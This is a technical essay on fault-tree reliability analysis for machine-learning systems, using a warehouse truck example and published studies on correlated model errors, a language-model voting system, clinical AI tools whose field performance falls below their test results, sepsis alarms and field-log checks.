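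Two studies measured this correlation. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading companies' models on 568 questions. Some of that comes from the events, since a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, but the study cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models to estimate quantities and found a correlation of 0.59 between single answers from different models. By the formula for effective sample size, 30 such answers carry about as much information as 1.65 independent ones. To check whether mistakes in the answer key could explain the result, the study removed the roughly 5.5% of items that looked suspicious, which barely changed the errors.

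In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) propose measuring the overlap in object detectors' errors object by object. Their coverage score is one minus the share of objects that every detector gets wrong, averaged over images. No way of combining the detectors can do better than this score, because combining them can't correct an error they all make. The score also counts false alarms as errors, so an analyst can adapt it for a fault tree by counting only missed objects.

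The correct gate depends on how the system combines its detectors. If one detection is enough to stop the truck, the system misses an obstacle only when every detector misses it, which is an AND gate. If two of three detectors must agree, any two misses are enough for the system to miss the obstacle. If three detectors each miss 4% of obstacles independently, at least two miss the same obstacle 0.47% of the time, 73 times as often as all three do.

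### A person under the AND gate

Many fault trees include a human check on the network's output. Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, drew such a tree for a hospital imaging process, where the top event is that a patient gets the wrong treatment. A physician reviews the network's output before deciding on treatment. A wrong output leads to harm only if the physician also fails to notice it, so the tree joins the two events with an AND gate. Mercolli and colleagues conclude that even an unreliable network can fit into a safe process, and that a clinic could in principle apply all its quality checks to the physicians' decision, but they advise against relying on a single barrier when the risk is high.

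Their tree has no probabilities, but an analyst might add them by multiplying the network's error rate by the physicians'. If the network is wrong on 5% of scans and physicians misread 5%, the product is 0.0025. This assumes that physicians do as well on the scans the network got wrong as on the others. The study's risk table suggests otherwise. It lists "faulty ML output" as a cause of wrong interpretation by physicians and scores its frequency at 6 out of 10, compared with 3 for ordinary human error. The second input to the gate should be the probability that a physician overlooks the error, given that the network has made one. If that is 30%, the gate gives 0.015, which is six times as high.

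Physician and network errors can be dependent because physicians see the network's answer and may trust it, and because some cases are hard for everybody. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, trained five network designs on a public collection of skin images and had each image classified by networks that had not trained on it. The number of images that every network misclassified was significantly higher than chance would explain, based on 100,000 trials in which the researchers shuffled each network's errors among the images.

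They then showed 190 of the hard images and 80 that every network had classified correctly to six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience. Agreement with the true diagnosis, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.61 on the easy images and 0.08 on the hard ones. The dermatologists also agreed less with each other on the hard images. Blur partly explained this, and the dermatologists had trouble diagnosing 18 of the 270 images because of poor image quality.

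The study probably exaggerates the effect, since it compares images that all the networks misclassified with images that none did. Some of the hard images may also have wrong labels, in which case the networks and the dermatologists were both right. Still, an analyst who multiplied a network's error rate by the dermatologists' average error rate would greatly underestimate the chance that both misclassify such an image.

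There is also evidence that a network is better paired with a person than with another network. *LAION-C* (2025) tested models and people on heavily distorted images and found that their errors overlapped by 0.15 to 0.45, on a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) found that two people's errors overlap more than a person's and a model's, for almost all the models it tested. By that measure, adding a network to a human reader helps more than adding a second person.

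For two checkers with the same error rate, a value on this scale equals the correlation ρ. If a network and a person each missed 4%, values of 0.15 and 0.45 would give joint miss rates of 0.7% and 1.9%, about 5 and 12 times the 0.16% obtained by multiplying the two error rates. The values 0.15 and 0.45 come from classifying distorted photographs and may not transfer to a hospital. A clinic can measure the probability that physicians miss the network's errors by mixing scans the network got wrong into the normal workload, with the network's output on display, and counting how many of the errors physicians catch.

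### Three language models and a vote

A study from November 2026 feeds test results into a failure network of this kind and then checks the answer. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, looked at a program that reads the European Chemicals Agency's web page on a substance and returns its official hazard statements. Three language models read the same page, and the system keeps each statement that a majority of them report. An answer counts as correct only if the whole list matches the agency's. As a fault tree, with any two wrong models counted as a failure of the vote, the design looks like this:

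```
System returns a wrong list
└── OR
    ├── Voting program fails
    ├── Models 1 and 2 both wrong
    ├── Models 1 and 3 both wrong
    └── Models 2 and 3 both wrong
```

Every model processed nine substances, ten times each. On the seven substances with more than one hazard statement, GPT-5-mini was never wrong, Gemini 2.5 Flash was wrong in 7 of 69 runs, and the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B was wrong in 30 of 70. No model was wrong on the other two substances. Tunctürk and colleagues assumed that 80% of real requests would concern substances with several statements. They tried a wide set of Bayesian priors and recorded the lowest and highest mean failure probability.

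| Configuration | Failure probability per substance |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 0.0005–0.036 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 0.082–0.126 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone | 0.339–0.377 |
| Vote, calculated from the three models | 0.036–0.062 |
| Vote, estimated from the voted answers | 0.012–0.050 |

The vote was much better than the two weaker models, but it did not clearly beat the best one, GPT-5-mini. That model is almost never wrong, so nearly all of the failure probability calculated from the tree comes from the other two models being wrong together and outvoting it. A designer deciding whether to use the vote should therefore compare it with the best single model instead of the average one.

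The calculation assumes that the voting program fails once in 1,000 requests. The program is a single point of failure because it sits directly under the OR gate, so adding models cannot lower its contribution. If it failed on 5% of requests, the system's failure probability would range from 0.083 to 0.108, and even the lower end would be no better than Gemini alone. The freight train's voter, which compares the three pairs, is also a single point of failure, but the final formula has no term for it. If that voter wrongly reported a clear track for just 1.2 obstacles in a million, it would use up the whole limit.

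In the actual runs, the vote corrected 36 of the 37 wrong answers. The tree doesn't include the events that led to the one failure. A server error had removed Gemini's answer, so the two remaining models had to agree, and one of them left out a statement. An analyst has to include what the system does when a component gives no answer, as happened with the scans that the Dublin clot detector never analysed.

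Tunctürk and colleagues also varied the share of common-cause failures from 0 to 1, which raised the upper end of the range only from 0.062 to 0.072. The increase is small because they define the share as a fraction of the best model's failures, and the best model rarely fails. Two wrong models are enough to lose the vote, but this definition leaves out pages that Gemini and Qwen get wrong and GPT-5-mini gets right. If every Gemini failure coincided with a Qwen failure, the vote would be wrong as often as Gemini, at 0.082 or more.

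The data can't settle how often both models are wrong on the same run. If their errors were independent, we would expect about three such runs, and there were none. But Gemini's seven failures all came from one substance and Qwen's thirty from three others, and two such sets of substances would fail to overlap four times out of seven by chance. Repeated runs on the same substance aren't independent, but the ranges in the table treat them as if they were. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted substances instead of runs, GPT-5-mini's range became 0.004 to 0.34 and the vote's 0.05 to 0.41. Nine hand-picked substances are not enough to tell whether GPT-5-mini or the vote is better.

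### Ranges, and the event that dominates

An analyst can calculate an AND/OR tree once with every input at its lowest value and once with every input at its highest, as Tunctürk and colleagues did for their network. The true value lies between the two results if each input lies in its range and the tree models dependence between events correctly. The simplest way to account for uncertainty about dependence is to give the fraction of failures that events share a range too.

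For the warehouse truck, suppose that 10% of the scanner's misses come from causes that also defeat the network, and that this share could be anywhere from 0 to 50%. The other inputs could be half or twice their original values. Changing one input at a time and leaving the others at their central values gives the following collision probabilities per obstacle:

| Input | Range | Collision probability |
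|---|---|---|
| Network misses | 0.01–0.04 | 0.00012–0.00015 |
| Scanner misses | 0.0005–0.002 | 0.00007–0.00025 |
| Share of scanner misses that also defeat the network | 0–0.5 | 0.00003–0.00052 |
| Brakes fail | 0.000005–0.00002 | 0.00012–0.00014 |

The central value is 0.00013, and the range is 0.00001 to 0.00106 with all inputs at their extremes. The network is by far the least reliable component, yet doubling its miss rate raises the result by only 14%. Varying the shared fraction changes the result by a factor of 17.

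Safety analysts also rank basic events with importance measures, two of which Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025) define in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*. Birnbaum importance is the probability of the top event if the basic event happens, minus its probability if it doesn't. Risk reduction worth is the top event's probability divided by what it would be if the basic event never happened. For the truck's central values:

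| Basic event | Probability | Birnbaum importance | Risk reduction worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cause defeats both detectors | 0.0001 | 1 | 4.6 |
| Network misses on its own | 0.02 | 0.0009 | 1.2 |
| Scanner misses on its own | 0.0009 | 0.02 | 1.2 |
| Brakes fail | 0.00001 | 1 | 1.1 |

The brakes have a Birnbaum importance of 1 because their failure always causes a collision, but they fail so rarely that perfect brakes would hardly reduce the risk. Risk reduction worth is more useful for deciding what to improve. In the tree without a shared cause, the network and the scanner each had a risk reduction worth of 3, so the analyst would have tried to improve one of them.

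Gansch and colleagues use an example with invented data to show that a fault tree can also give misleading results about environmental conditions. In the example, dense traffic hides objects from one of a car's two sensors and makes the other miss objects. Their fault tree treats dense traffic and hidden objects as independent, while their Bayesian network links them. The Birnbaum importance of hidden objects is about 30% higher in the Bayesian network. The fault tree also implies that the system would never miss an object without dense traffic, because dense traffic appears in every cut set. In the Bayesian network, the sensors can also fail in light traffic, and removing dense traffic reduces misses by a factor of 3.6. Part of the difference comes from the network's gates, which are slightly imperfect by design.

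For the truck, the next step is to measure the share of the scanner's misses that the network also misses. The warehouse could collect obstacles that the scanner has failed to detect and show them to the network. If the network detected all of 60 such obstacles, the 95% upper limit on that share would be about 5%, and the collision probability would be at most 0.00006. Collecting them would be difficult because the scanner misses one obstacle in 1,000, so 60 misses would take about 60,000 obstacles.

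## Published comparisons of test error with failures in use

Hospital software is a good source of comparisons between test error and error in use, because doctors often eventually learn what was wrong with the patient. The published figures mostly give sensitivity, but a fault tree needs the miss rate, which is one minus sensitivity. If sensitivity falls from 95% in testing to 87% in use, it drops by only about a twelfth, but the miss rate rises from 5% to 13%. An analyst who used the test figure would underestimate the miss rate by a factor of 2.6.

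### Brain bleeds on CT scans

Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, pooled 45 studies of software that looks for bleeding inside the skull. Of these, 29 tested research algorithms and 16 covered commercial tools. The sensitivity of the commercial tools was 0.077 lower in clinical use than in benchmark tests, a relative fall of 8.1%. Dividing 0.077 by 0.081 gives the benchmark sensitivity, 0.951, and the other miss rates follow in the same way:

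| | Benchmark miss rate | Miss rate in clinical use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research algorithms | 5.7% | 12.3% | 2.2 |
| Commercial tools | 4.9% | 12.6% | 2.6 |
| Commercial tools, epidural bleeds only | 5.0% | 18.4% | 3.7 |

The ratios are approximate because the published drops are given to only two or three digits. For the commercial tools, rounding alone means the ratio could be anywhere from about 2.2 to 3.1.

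The other tables in the paper are roughly consistent with this. The pooled miss rate of all the commercial tools is 10.1%, which lies between the benchmark and clinical figures, as expected if the pool contains both kinds of study. Another table gives miss rates in clinical use for 11 products, ranging from 7.8% to 15.0% with an unweighted average of 10.1%. Dividing that average by a benchmark miss rate of 4.9% gives a ratio of 2.1 instead of 2.6. Technical failures affected another 1.9% to 5.2% of scans and need their own basic event, as in the Dublin clot study.

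The epidural figure is weaker. Epidural bleeds collect between the skull and the outer covering of the brain and often need urgent surgery. Alhasan and colleagues call them the hardest type to detect, but their own pooled miss rates show this only for the research algorithms:

| Type of bleed | Research algorithms | Commercial tools |
|---|---|---|
| Epidural | 25.1% | 15.5% |
| Subdural (under the outer covering) | 13.2% | 16.5% |
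| Subarachnoid (in the fluid around the brain) | 20.1% | 16.4% |
| Inside the brain's fluid chambers | 11.8% | 11.6% |
| Inside the brain tissue | 9.1% | 5.2% |
| Any bleed | 11.0% | 10.1% |

The pooled epidural miss rate for commercial tools, 15.5%, comes from only four studies, and its 95% interval of 4.2% to 26.8% is too wide to rank the three hardest bleed types for those tools. A breakdown by product lists epidural miss rates for three tools of 0%, 5.7% (for epidural and subdural bleeds together) and 9.3%, all below the pooled rate. If these are three of the four studies, the fourth must have had a much higher miss rate, and the ratio of 3.7 may depend heavily on one hospital.

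That breakdown also shows how much results vary for one product. In tests at three hospitals, the Aidoc tool missed 11.0%, 12.8% and 31.8% of bleeds. The hospitals may have used different versions, and their patients differed, but the highest rate is still 2.9 times the lowest, a wider gap than the one between benchmark and clinic.

The main limit of the comparison, which Alhasan and colleagues acknowledge, is that the benchmark and clinical figures come from different studies, and nobody tested the same tools in both settings. If the benchmark studies covered better products or clearer scans, part of the ratio comes from those differences rather than from the move into the clinic. The studies also used radiologists' reports or consensus readings as the truth, so their miss rates, like the one from Dublin, are probably too low.

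### Tests at other hospitals

A more common comparison is external validation, in which researchers test a finished network on data from a hospital or collection not used in its development. The held-out and external tests use the same network, which removes the main weakness of the brain-bleed comparison. But researchers usually run the external test on stored images, so it measures the effect of different patients and scanners but not of the other conditions of daily use.

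Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022), in *Radiology artificial intelligence*, reviewed 535 studies from 2015 to 2019 and found 77 whose internal and external results could be compared. External performance was 6% lower than internal performance on average, ranging from 4% higher to 44% lower. In 60 of the 77, the fall was 10% or less.

These percentages are not changes in miss rate. The most common main score in the reviewed studies was Dice, which measures how much an outline drawn by the network overlaps one drawn by an expert, and only 40 studies used sensitivity and specificity. If the average fall applied to accuracy, which had a median of 89.4%, it would multiply the error by 1.5, from 10.6% to about 16%. The 44% fall would multiply the error by 4.7, to about 50%.

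Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022) reviewed 86 algorithms in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*. Performance was lower on external data than on internal data for 70 of them, by at least 0.05 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for 42 and by at least 0.10 for 21. A 0.05 drop in accuracy doubles the error if accuracy starts at 0.95, but raises it by a quarter if accuracy starts at 0.80.

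Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, found only six studies that met their criteria, but four of them give sensitivity and specificity for both tests, so both kinds of error are available:

| Task | Miss rate, internal | Miss rate, external | Ratio | False alarm rate, internal | False alarm rate, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
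| COVID-19 on chest CT | 12.1% | 16.6% | 1.4 | 12.8% | 8.8% |
| Prostate cancer on MRI | 4% | 5% | 1.3 | 32% | 33% |
| Throat MRI | 20.5% | 25.7% | 1.3 | 9% | 7.2% |
| Neck fractures on CT | 15% | 14% | 0.9 | 6% | 30% |

(The review gives the task of the throat study as prostate cancer, which must be a slip.)

For COVID-19 and the throat scans, misses rose while false alarms fell. An analyst would expect this if the networks gave lower scores to the new hospital's images overall, so that fewer cases of either kind crossed the threshold. Lowering the threshold at the new hospital would then recover some of the missed cases but cause more false alarms. The miss rate would therefore have risen partly because the networks were less able to tell the two kinds of case apart, and partly because the threshold no longer suited the data, which is easy to correct.

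The fracture detector's miss rate barely changed on a group of older patients, but its false alarm rate rose fivefold, so a finding of "no fall" needs a closer look. The original test error rates would have been roughly right in a fault tree for missed fractures but five times too low in one for unnecessary treatment. The evidence for the stable miss rate is also thin. Suleman and colleagues' sample had 50 patients with fractures and 50 without, so the 14% miss rate represents seven misses, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 27%.

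Comparisons between pools of studies give similar ratios. *Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection* reports a pooled sensitivity of 89% for 15 studies that tested on their own data and 83% for eight that tested on external data. The miss rate rises from 11% to 17%, a ratio of about 1.5, while the false alarm rate falls from 17% to 15%. As in the brain bleed comparison, the two pools contain different networks.

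Sometimes the test error is too low because the internal test is flawed. In *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, Pinto Neto and Pinho (2026) assessed 264 studies of programs that recognise Parkinson's disease from brain scans, voices, handwriting and other data, and found a median accuracy of 95.3%. They cite a critique of studies that cut each brain scan into slices and let slices from one patient appear in both the training and test data, which raised accuracy by about 26 percentage points. Counted by patient, accuracy was only about 67%, so the true error was about 33%, nearly five times the 7% or so that the faulty test would have given. This difference comes from the flawed test and would exist even if the hospital and its scanner never changed.

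Only 20 of the 264 studies tested on independent data, and ten of those allowed a like-for-like comparison. Performance fell in eight and rose in two. One network that combined several kinds of data was right on 97.5% of cases in its own collection and on 96.2% and 95.8% in two others. Its accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in each, but its error rate was 1.5 and 1.7 times as high.

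### Which results reach print

Hospitals that test a network on their own patients may not publish poor results, and developers may not either. Kelly and colleagues suspect such publication bias because so many of the external results they found were good. Their 77 pairs come from 535 studies, so about six in seven studies had no pair. If the missing results are worse than the published ones, the average fall of 6% is an underestimate.

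The bias could also go in the opposite direction for products already on the market. Independent researchers have more reason to test a tool they distrust, and a large failure makes a more interesting paper than a confirmation. The size of both effects is unknown.

External test sets can also be unusually easy. Yu and colleagues advise caution when a network does better on outside data, because some training cases may have leaked into the outside set or the set may not represent real patients. Pearson, in *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*, a trade-press report on their review, mentions a public collection of breast ultrasound images that contained very straightforward examples. A good result on that collection is weak evidence of how a network will perform in a clinic, which also sees difficult cases.

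### Two tools in daily use

Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy (2026), in *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, examined 650 consecutive scans at a US hospital that already used a commercial tool for finding lung nodules, small spots that may be early cancers. The tool's output agreed fully with the radiologist's report on 104 scans. It differed on 340 scans (52.3%) about a nodule important enough to affect the patient's care.

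The 52.3% figure combines several kinds of error, so it is not a failure probability. Of the 340 scans with errors, 70 had a wrong nodule size, 50 a wrong location in the lung and 40 a wrong nodule type. The remaining 180 had detection errors, which include false alarms as well as misses. The study doesn't report the tool's sensitivity or a benchmark figure, so it gives no miss rate and no ratio of errors in use to test errors.

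Problems with the reference could make 340 too low or too high. As in Dublin, the radiologists could see the tool's output while writing their reports, which probably increased agreement. The study defines important nodules as generally 6 millimetres or larger, yet its two illustrated examples of missed important nodules measure 4 and 2 millimetres. If the reviewers often counted such small nodules, 340 is too high.

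A clearer before-and-after comparison exists for a prostate cancer detector, though it concerns false alarms. Bolocan, Mitoi and colleagues (2025) report in *Artificial Intelligence in Prostate MRI* that the detector's specificity at a large US cancer centre fell from 81% in validation to 50% in use. Its false alarm rate therefore rose from 19% to 50%, a factor of 2.6, and the hospital stopped using the tool after five months. Their paper is a review, so this account is second-hand.

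They give several reasons for the fall. In the validation data, 45% of patients had cancer, against 25% in the clinic. The validation images had also been selected for quality, and the network had learned quirks of particular sites. A lower cancer rate cannot by itself raise the false alarm rate, so the selected images and learned quirks more likely caused that rise.

### A sepsis alarm in American hospitals

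Epic Systems sells electronic health record software and programs that calculate risk scores from the records. One of these programs is for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that hospitals try to catch early. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) compares Epic's own figures for its programs with independent results from 22 studies. The first version of the sepsis program is a form of logistic regression, and the second combines many decision trees. An analyst would face the same question about it as about a neural network, because its developer supplies a test score and hospitals rely on its output.

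The scores are AUCs, on which 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect:

| What the program predicts | Epic's figure | Independent studies |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Death, to prompt end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Readmission to hospital | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 (one study) |

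The programs for deterioration and for death in intensive care kept almost exactly the same performance, so performance does not always fall, even among programs made by one company. Results varied widely around the averages, however. The deterioration score had an AUC of 0.63 in one group of COVID-19 patients and 0.85 in one hospital in the Yale New Haven system.

None of these rows gives a ratio of miss rates, because an AUC does not determine the miss rate. At the Yale hospitals, the deterioration score had an AUC of 0.80. It missed 50% of the patients who deteriorated at an alarm threshold of 41 and 76% at a threshold of 54. For the sepsis program, two independent studies at the University of Michigan measured miss rates of 67% and 62% at a threshold of 6. Patel and colleagues list no sensitivity from Epic for comparison.

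The second version of Epic's sepsis program did about as well in use as in Epic's own tests, or better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The program's AUCs there were 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92, compared with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported. One likely reason is that each health system first tuned the program on its own past patients, so the program in use differed slightly from the one Epic had tested.

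The alarm threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital could not have copied another hospital's threshold. With a threshold of 37, the first system would have missed more than the intended 40% of cases, although its AUC would have been the same.

The 40% miss rate also leaves out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour, before the program had a blood count. Wong and colleagues excluded them on Epic's advice. These patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases in one health system. If they count as misses, the program caught 0.6 × 0.699, or 42%, of the cases there, and its miss rate was 58% instead of 40%. In a fault tree, these early cases need their own basic event, as do the technical failures of the brain-bleed tools.

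The choice of reference definition can change a program's measured performance nearly as much as the move from developer to hospital. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran one version of the program on 198,494 hospital visits and checked it against three official definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on the definition. The patients and the program's scores were the same each time, so the AUC would fall by 0.09 if a developer tested against the first definition and a hospital used the last.

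The AUC for the middle definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues kept only predictions made before the first order for a lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. An analyst who puts the program and the doctor under one AND gate needs the lower figure, because an alarm adds no protection once the doctor has already acted.

The unit of evaluation has a similar effect. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUC of 0.86 when each hospital stay counts once and 0.62 when each of the program's repeated predictions counts separately. Comparing a per-stay AUC from one study with a per-prediction AUC from another would wrongly suggest that the program performs much worse in use.

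### Face recognition, malware and driving

Outside medicine, the miss rate in use is often harder to measure. When police scan a crowd for people on a watch list, officers can check each alert and count the false ones, but they don't learn how many listed people walked past without an alert unless volunteers whose photographs are on the list also walk past the cameras.

Error rates from tests and from use also differ in their units. A laboratory test of face recognition can measure the chance that photographs of two different people match, whereas a street camera system compares each passer-by with everyone on a watchlist. If the chance of a false match is one in a million per comparison and the list has 10,000 names, about 1% of passers-by trigger a false alert. This is 10,000 times the laboratory rate, even though the system performs exactly as it did in the test. A fair comparison therefore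 needs the same threshold and list length in the test and in use.

Attackers keep writing new malware, which makes it hard to estimate a detector's miss rate in use from a held-out test. If developers split a collection of programs at random, close relatives of the test programs end up in the training data. In time-ordered testing, they train on programs from before a certain date and test on later ones. The difference between the two miss rates shows how much the random split understates the miss rate on later programs. But even the time-ordered test covers only malware that somebody eventually recognised, and it doesn't measure misses on customers' computers.

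In driving, test results and failures in use are hard to compare because they are based on different events, as are the PointPillars detector's benchmark score and its severe misses in recorded driving. A valid comparison would apply the same definition of a miss to the benchmark and to labelled recordings from cars in ordinary use.

### Why no single correction factor follows

Alhasan and colleagues advise hospitals to expect a sensitivity about 7% to 8% lower in practice than in the vendor's validation. An analyst might be tempted to build this into the fault tree as a standard correction. Their commercial brain-bleed result supports at least three versions of it. The analyst could subtract 7.7 percentage points from the sensitivity, reduce the sensitivity by 8.1% of its value, or multiply the miss rate by 2.6. For a tool with a test miss rate near 5%, the choice makes no difference, but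 for other tools it does:

| Test miss rate | Subtract 7.7 points from sensitivity | Reduce sensitivity by 8.1% | Multiply miss rate by 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27.7% | 26.5% | 52% |
| 5% | 12.7% | 12.7% | 13% |
| 1% | 8.7% | 9.0% | 2.6% |
| 0.1% | 7.8% | 8.2% | 0.26% |

At a test miss rate of 0.1%, the versions give results that differ by a factor of about 30. Which version is right at that rate can't be determined from the published pairs, because the lowest test miss rate among them is 4%. Many fault trees require probabilities far below 4%, such as Pai's 2 in 10,000 per runway sign, and extrapolating that far would be guesswork.

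A multiplier also fails when the test finds no errors. At least 16 of the Parkinson's studies reported an accuracy of exactly 100%, so multiplying their error rates by 2.6 still gives zero. Those error rates need an upper limit based on the number of patients before any adjustment for the field makes sense.

The ratios vary too much to average. The miss rates in the external tests changed by factors of 0.9 to 1.4, and those for brain bleeds by 2.2 to 3.7. Analysts also have little basis for predicting from a network's design or data which end of the range to expect. Yu and colleagues found no study characteristic associated with the size of the fall in performance among their 86 algorithms. Suleman and colleagues found smaller falls for networks trained on data from several hospitals, but with six studies this is only suggestive.

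Part of the reason is that a badly placed threshold, older patients, a different definition of the disease, and a leak between training and test data are unrelated causes that can each produce the same ratio. A hospital that has already corrected its threshold would correct for it twice if it applied the average ratio.

An analyst can still use the published range to check whether the choice of ratio matters. For the warehouse truck, the network's test miss rate is 0.02, and ratios from 0.9 to 3.7 give a miss rate in use between 0.018 and 0.074. With the scanner as an independent backup, the collision probability per obstacle is then between 0.000028 and 0.000084. If both values are acceptable, the analyst can move on to the scanner and the brakes. Without the scanner, the truck hits between 18 and 74 of every 1,000 obstacles, which is unacceptable even at the lowest ratio. The calculation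 with the scanner assumes that whatever makes the network worse in use does not affect the scanner. Dust in the air, for example, could affect both.

### Splitting the gap by assumption

Instead of correcting the total, an analyst can ask which assumption of the test fails in use and measure the effect of each. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, propose this for language models that give medical advice. They write the gap between performance in use and performance on the benchmark as a sum, with one term for each assumption:

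performance in use − benchmark performance = Σ Γₐ

where Γₐ is the change that follows from dropping assumption a.

Their example is a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues, in which members of the public used language models to work out what was wrong in a described medical case. When the models received complete descriptions written by doctors, they named the right condition in 95% of cases. Raman and colleagues then dropped the benchmark's assumptions in turn:

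| Situation | Wrong | Added error | Ratio to the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's description, one message | 5% | | |
| Patient's own words, one message | 17% | 12 points | 3.4 |
| Patient's own words, conversation | 36% | 19 points | 2.1 |
| Person's own conclusion after the conversation | 66% | 30 points | 1.8 |

The total ratio is 13, far above any in the radiology studies. The step from the model's answer to the person's conclusion adds the most percentage points, but the change from doctors' to patients' wording has the largest ratio. A fault tree multiplies probabilities under its AND gates, so for a component with backups, the ratio is usually the more useful measure of which assumption matters most.

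When the same models had to recommend what to do, from treating oneself at home to going to hospital, they were wrong in 44% of cases on the benchmark, and the people who used them in the trial were wrong in 56%. The ratio is only 1.3, which shows again why a single factor would fail.

Raman and colleagues sort the assumptions by the evidence needed to test them. Task assumptions are about the conversation, such as who writes the question and whether there is one message or several. A developer can test these by collecting realistic conversations and scoring the answers. Outcome assumptions are about what happens afterwards, such as whether the person follows the advice, and testing them takes an experiment with real users. In this example, each group accounts for about half of the gap, so a better benchmark could have revealed at most about half of it.

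For a fault tree, this division is more than a matter of method, because the two halves belong to different events:

```
Person reaches the wrong conclusion           0.66
└── OR
    ├── Model's answer is wrong                0.36
    └── AND
        ├── Model's answer is right            0.64
        └── Person does not accept or use it   0.47
```

The value 0.47 makes the tree add up, since 0.64 × 0.47 is 0.30. The value is correct only if nobody reached the right conclusion after a wrong answer from the model. Some people surely did, because people in the trial who had no language model did no worse than those who had one. In that case, more than 47% of those who got a right answer from the model must have failed to use it. If the tree used the benchmark's 5% for the first event and left out the second, the probability of the top event would be 0.05.

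The method has weaknesses, some of which Raman and colleagues point out. The size of each step depends on the order in which the analyst drops the assumptions, so they treat the figures as a rough ranking. They analysed only one trial, and its numbers may not apply to other systems. The last step is what remained after the others, so it includes the effect of any unlisted assumption.

They also propose a short form, the BenchmarkCard, on which a benchmark's makers record who wrote the examples, whether each example contains all the necessary information, who makes the final decision and what the score measures. Someone planning to use the system then marks which of these hold in practice. Nobody has yet shown that such cards improve decisions, but a fault tree could include one for each basic event whose probability comes from a test.

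The truck's analyst could split the gap between its test and warehouse miss rates in the same way. The test miss rate was 1.7%, and adjusting for the share of obstacles that appear at night raised it to 4.5%. Suppose that repeating the test with a dusty lens cover, and weighting the result by how often the lens is dusty, raises it to 6%. If the network then misses 24 of 300 labelled obstacles from the warehouse, the observed rate is 8%, which leaves two percentage points unexplained. The 95% interval for 24 misses in 300 runs from about 5% to 12%, so the remainder may be due to chance. With 80 misses in 1,000, chance would probably not explain it, and the analyst would have to check the missed obstacles for a condition that is not on the list.

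## Checking the probability against field records and incidents

Labelling a batch of field obstacles gives one estimate of the miss rate. Once the truck is in service, the analyst can also compare the probability in the fault tree with evidence from the truck's logs and accident reports as they accumulate.

### Predicted and observed misses

Suppose the truck gets a new network with a claimed miss rate of 0.5% and meets 2,000 obstacles in the warehouse. At that rate, the expected number of misses is 2,000 × 0.005, or 10. If the log records 19, the analyst can use the binomial formula to find the probability that a network with a 0.5% miss rate would miss 19 or more. That probability is about 7 in 1,000, so the claimed rate is probably too low for this warehouse.

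The analyst should choose the warning threshold before looking at the log. With a threshold of 16 misses, a network that meets the claim triggers a false warning just under 5% of the time. A network that misses 1% of obstacles triggers the warning 84% of the time, but one that misses 0.75% triggers it only 43% of the time. Repeating the check on 2,000 new obstacles every month for a year gives a 45% chance of at least one false warning.

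Field records can refute a claim of a very low failure probability more easily than they can confirm it. If a network's true miss rate is 1 in 10,000, the expected number of misses in 2,000 obstacles is 0.2, and two or more would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. But a log with no misses is weak support for the claim, because a network with ten times that miss rate would also have no misses 14% of the time.

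The claimed 0.5% is also uncertain. If it comes from 5 misses in a test of 1,000 obstacles, and the true miss rate is the same in the test and the warehouse, there is about a 14% chance that at least 19 of the 24 misses would occur in the warehouse. The log is then only weak evidence against the claim. If the claim comes from 50 misses in 10,000, the chance that at least 19 of the 69 misses would occur in the warehouse is 1.6%.

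All these calculations assume that the misses are independent. If 12 of the 19 misses involve one dark pallet that stood in an aisle for a week, the log contains at most eight separate failures. The analyst should look at the misses before concluding that the network is worse than claimed.

### What field records leave out

People often notice a miss only if it has consequences. If warehouse staff report half of the misses, a network with a true miss rate of 1% will produce about 10 reports in 2,000 obstacles, the number expected if the claimed rate of 0.5% were correct and every miss were reported.

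Collision records are even less informative about the network. With a miss rate of 0.5% and the scanner and brakes as before, the fault tree gives about 0.000015 collisions per obstacle, or 0.03 in 2,000 obstacles. A year without a collision could therefore result from a good network or from a bad one with a good scanner. A log of every obstacle that the scanner detects but the network misses is better. This log still leaves out obstacles that both detectors miss, such as glass, so the analyst can't use it to estimate how often both fail at once.

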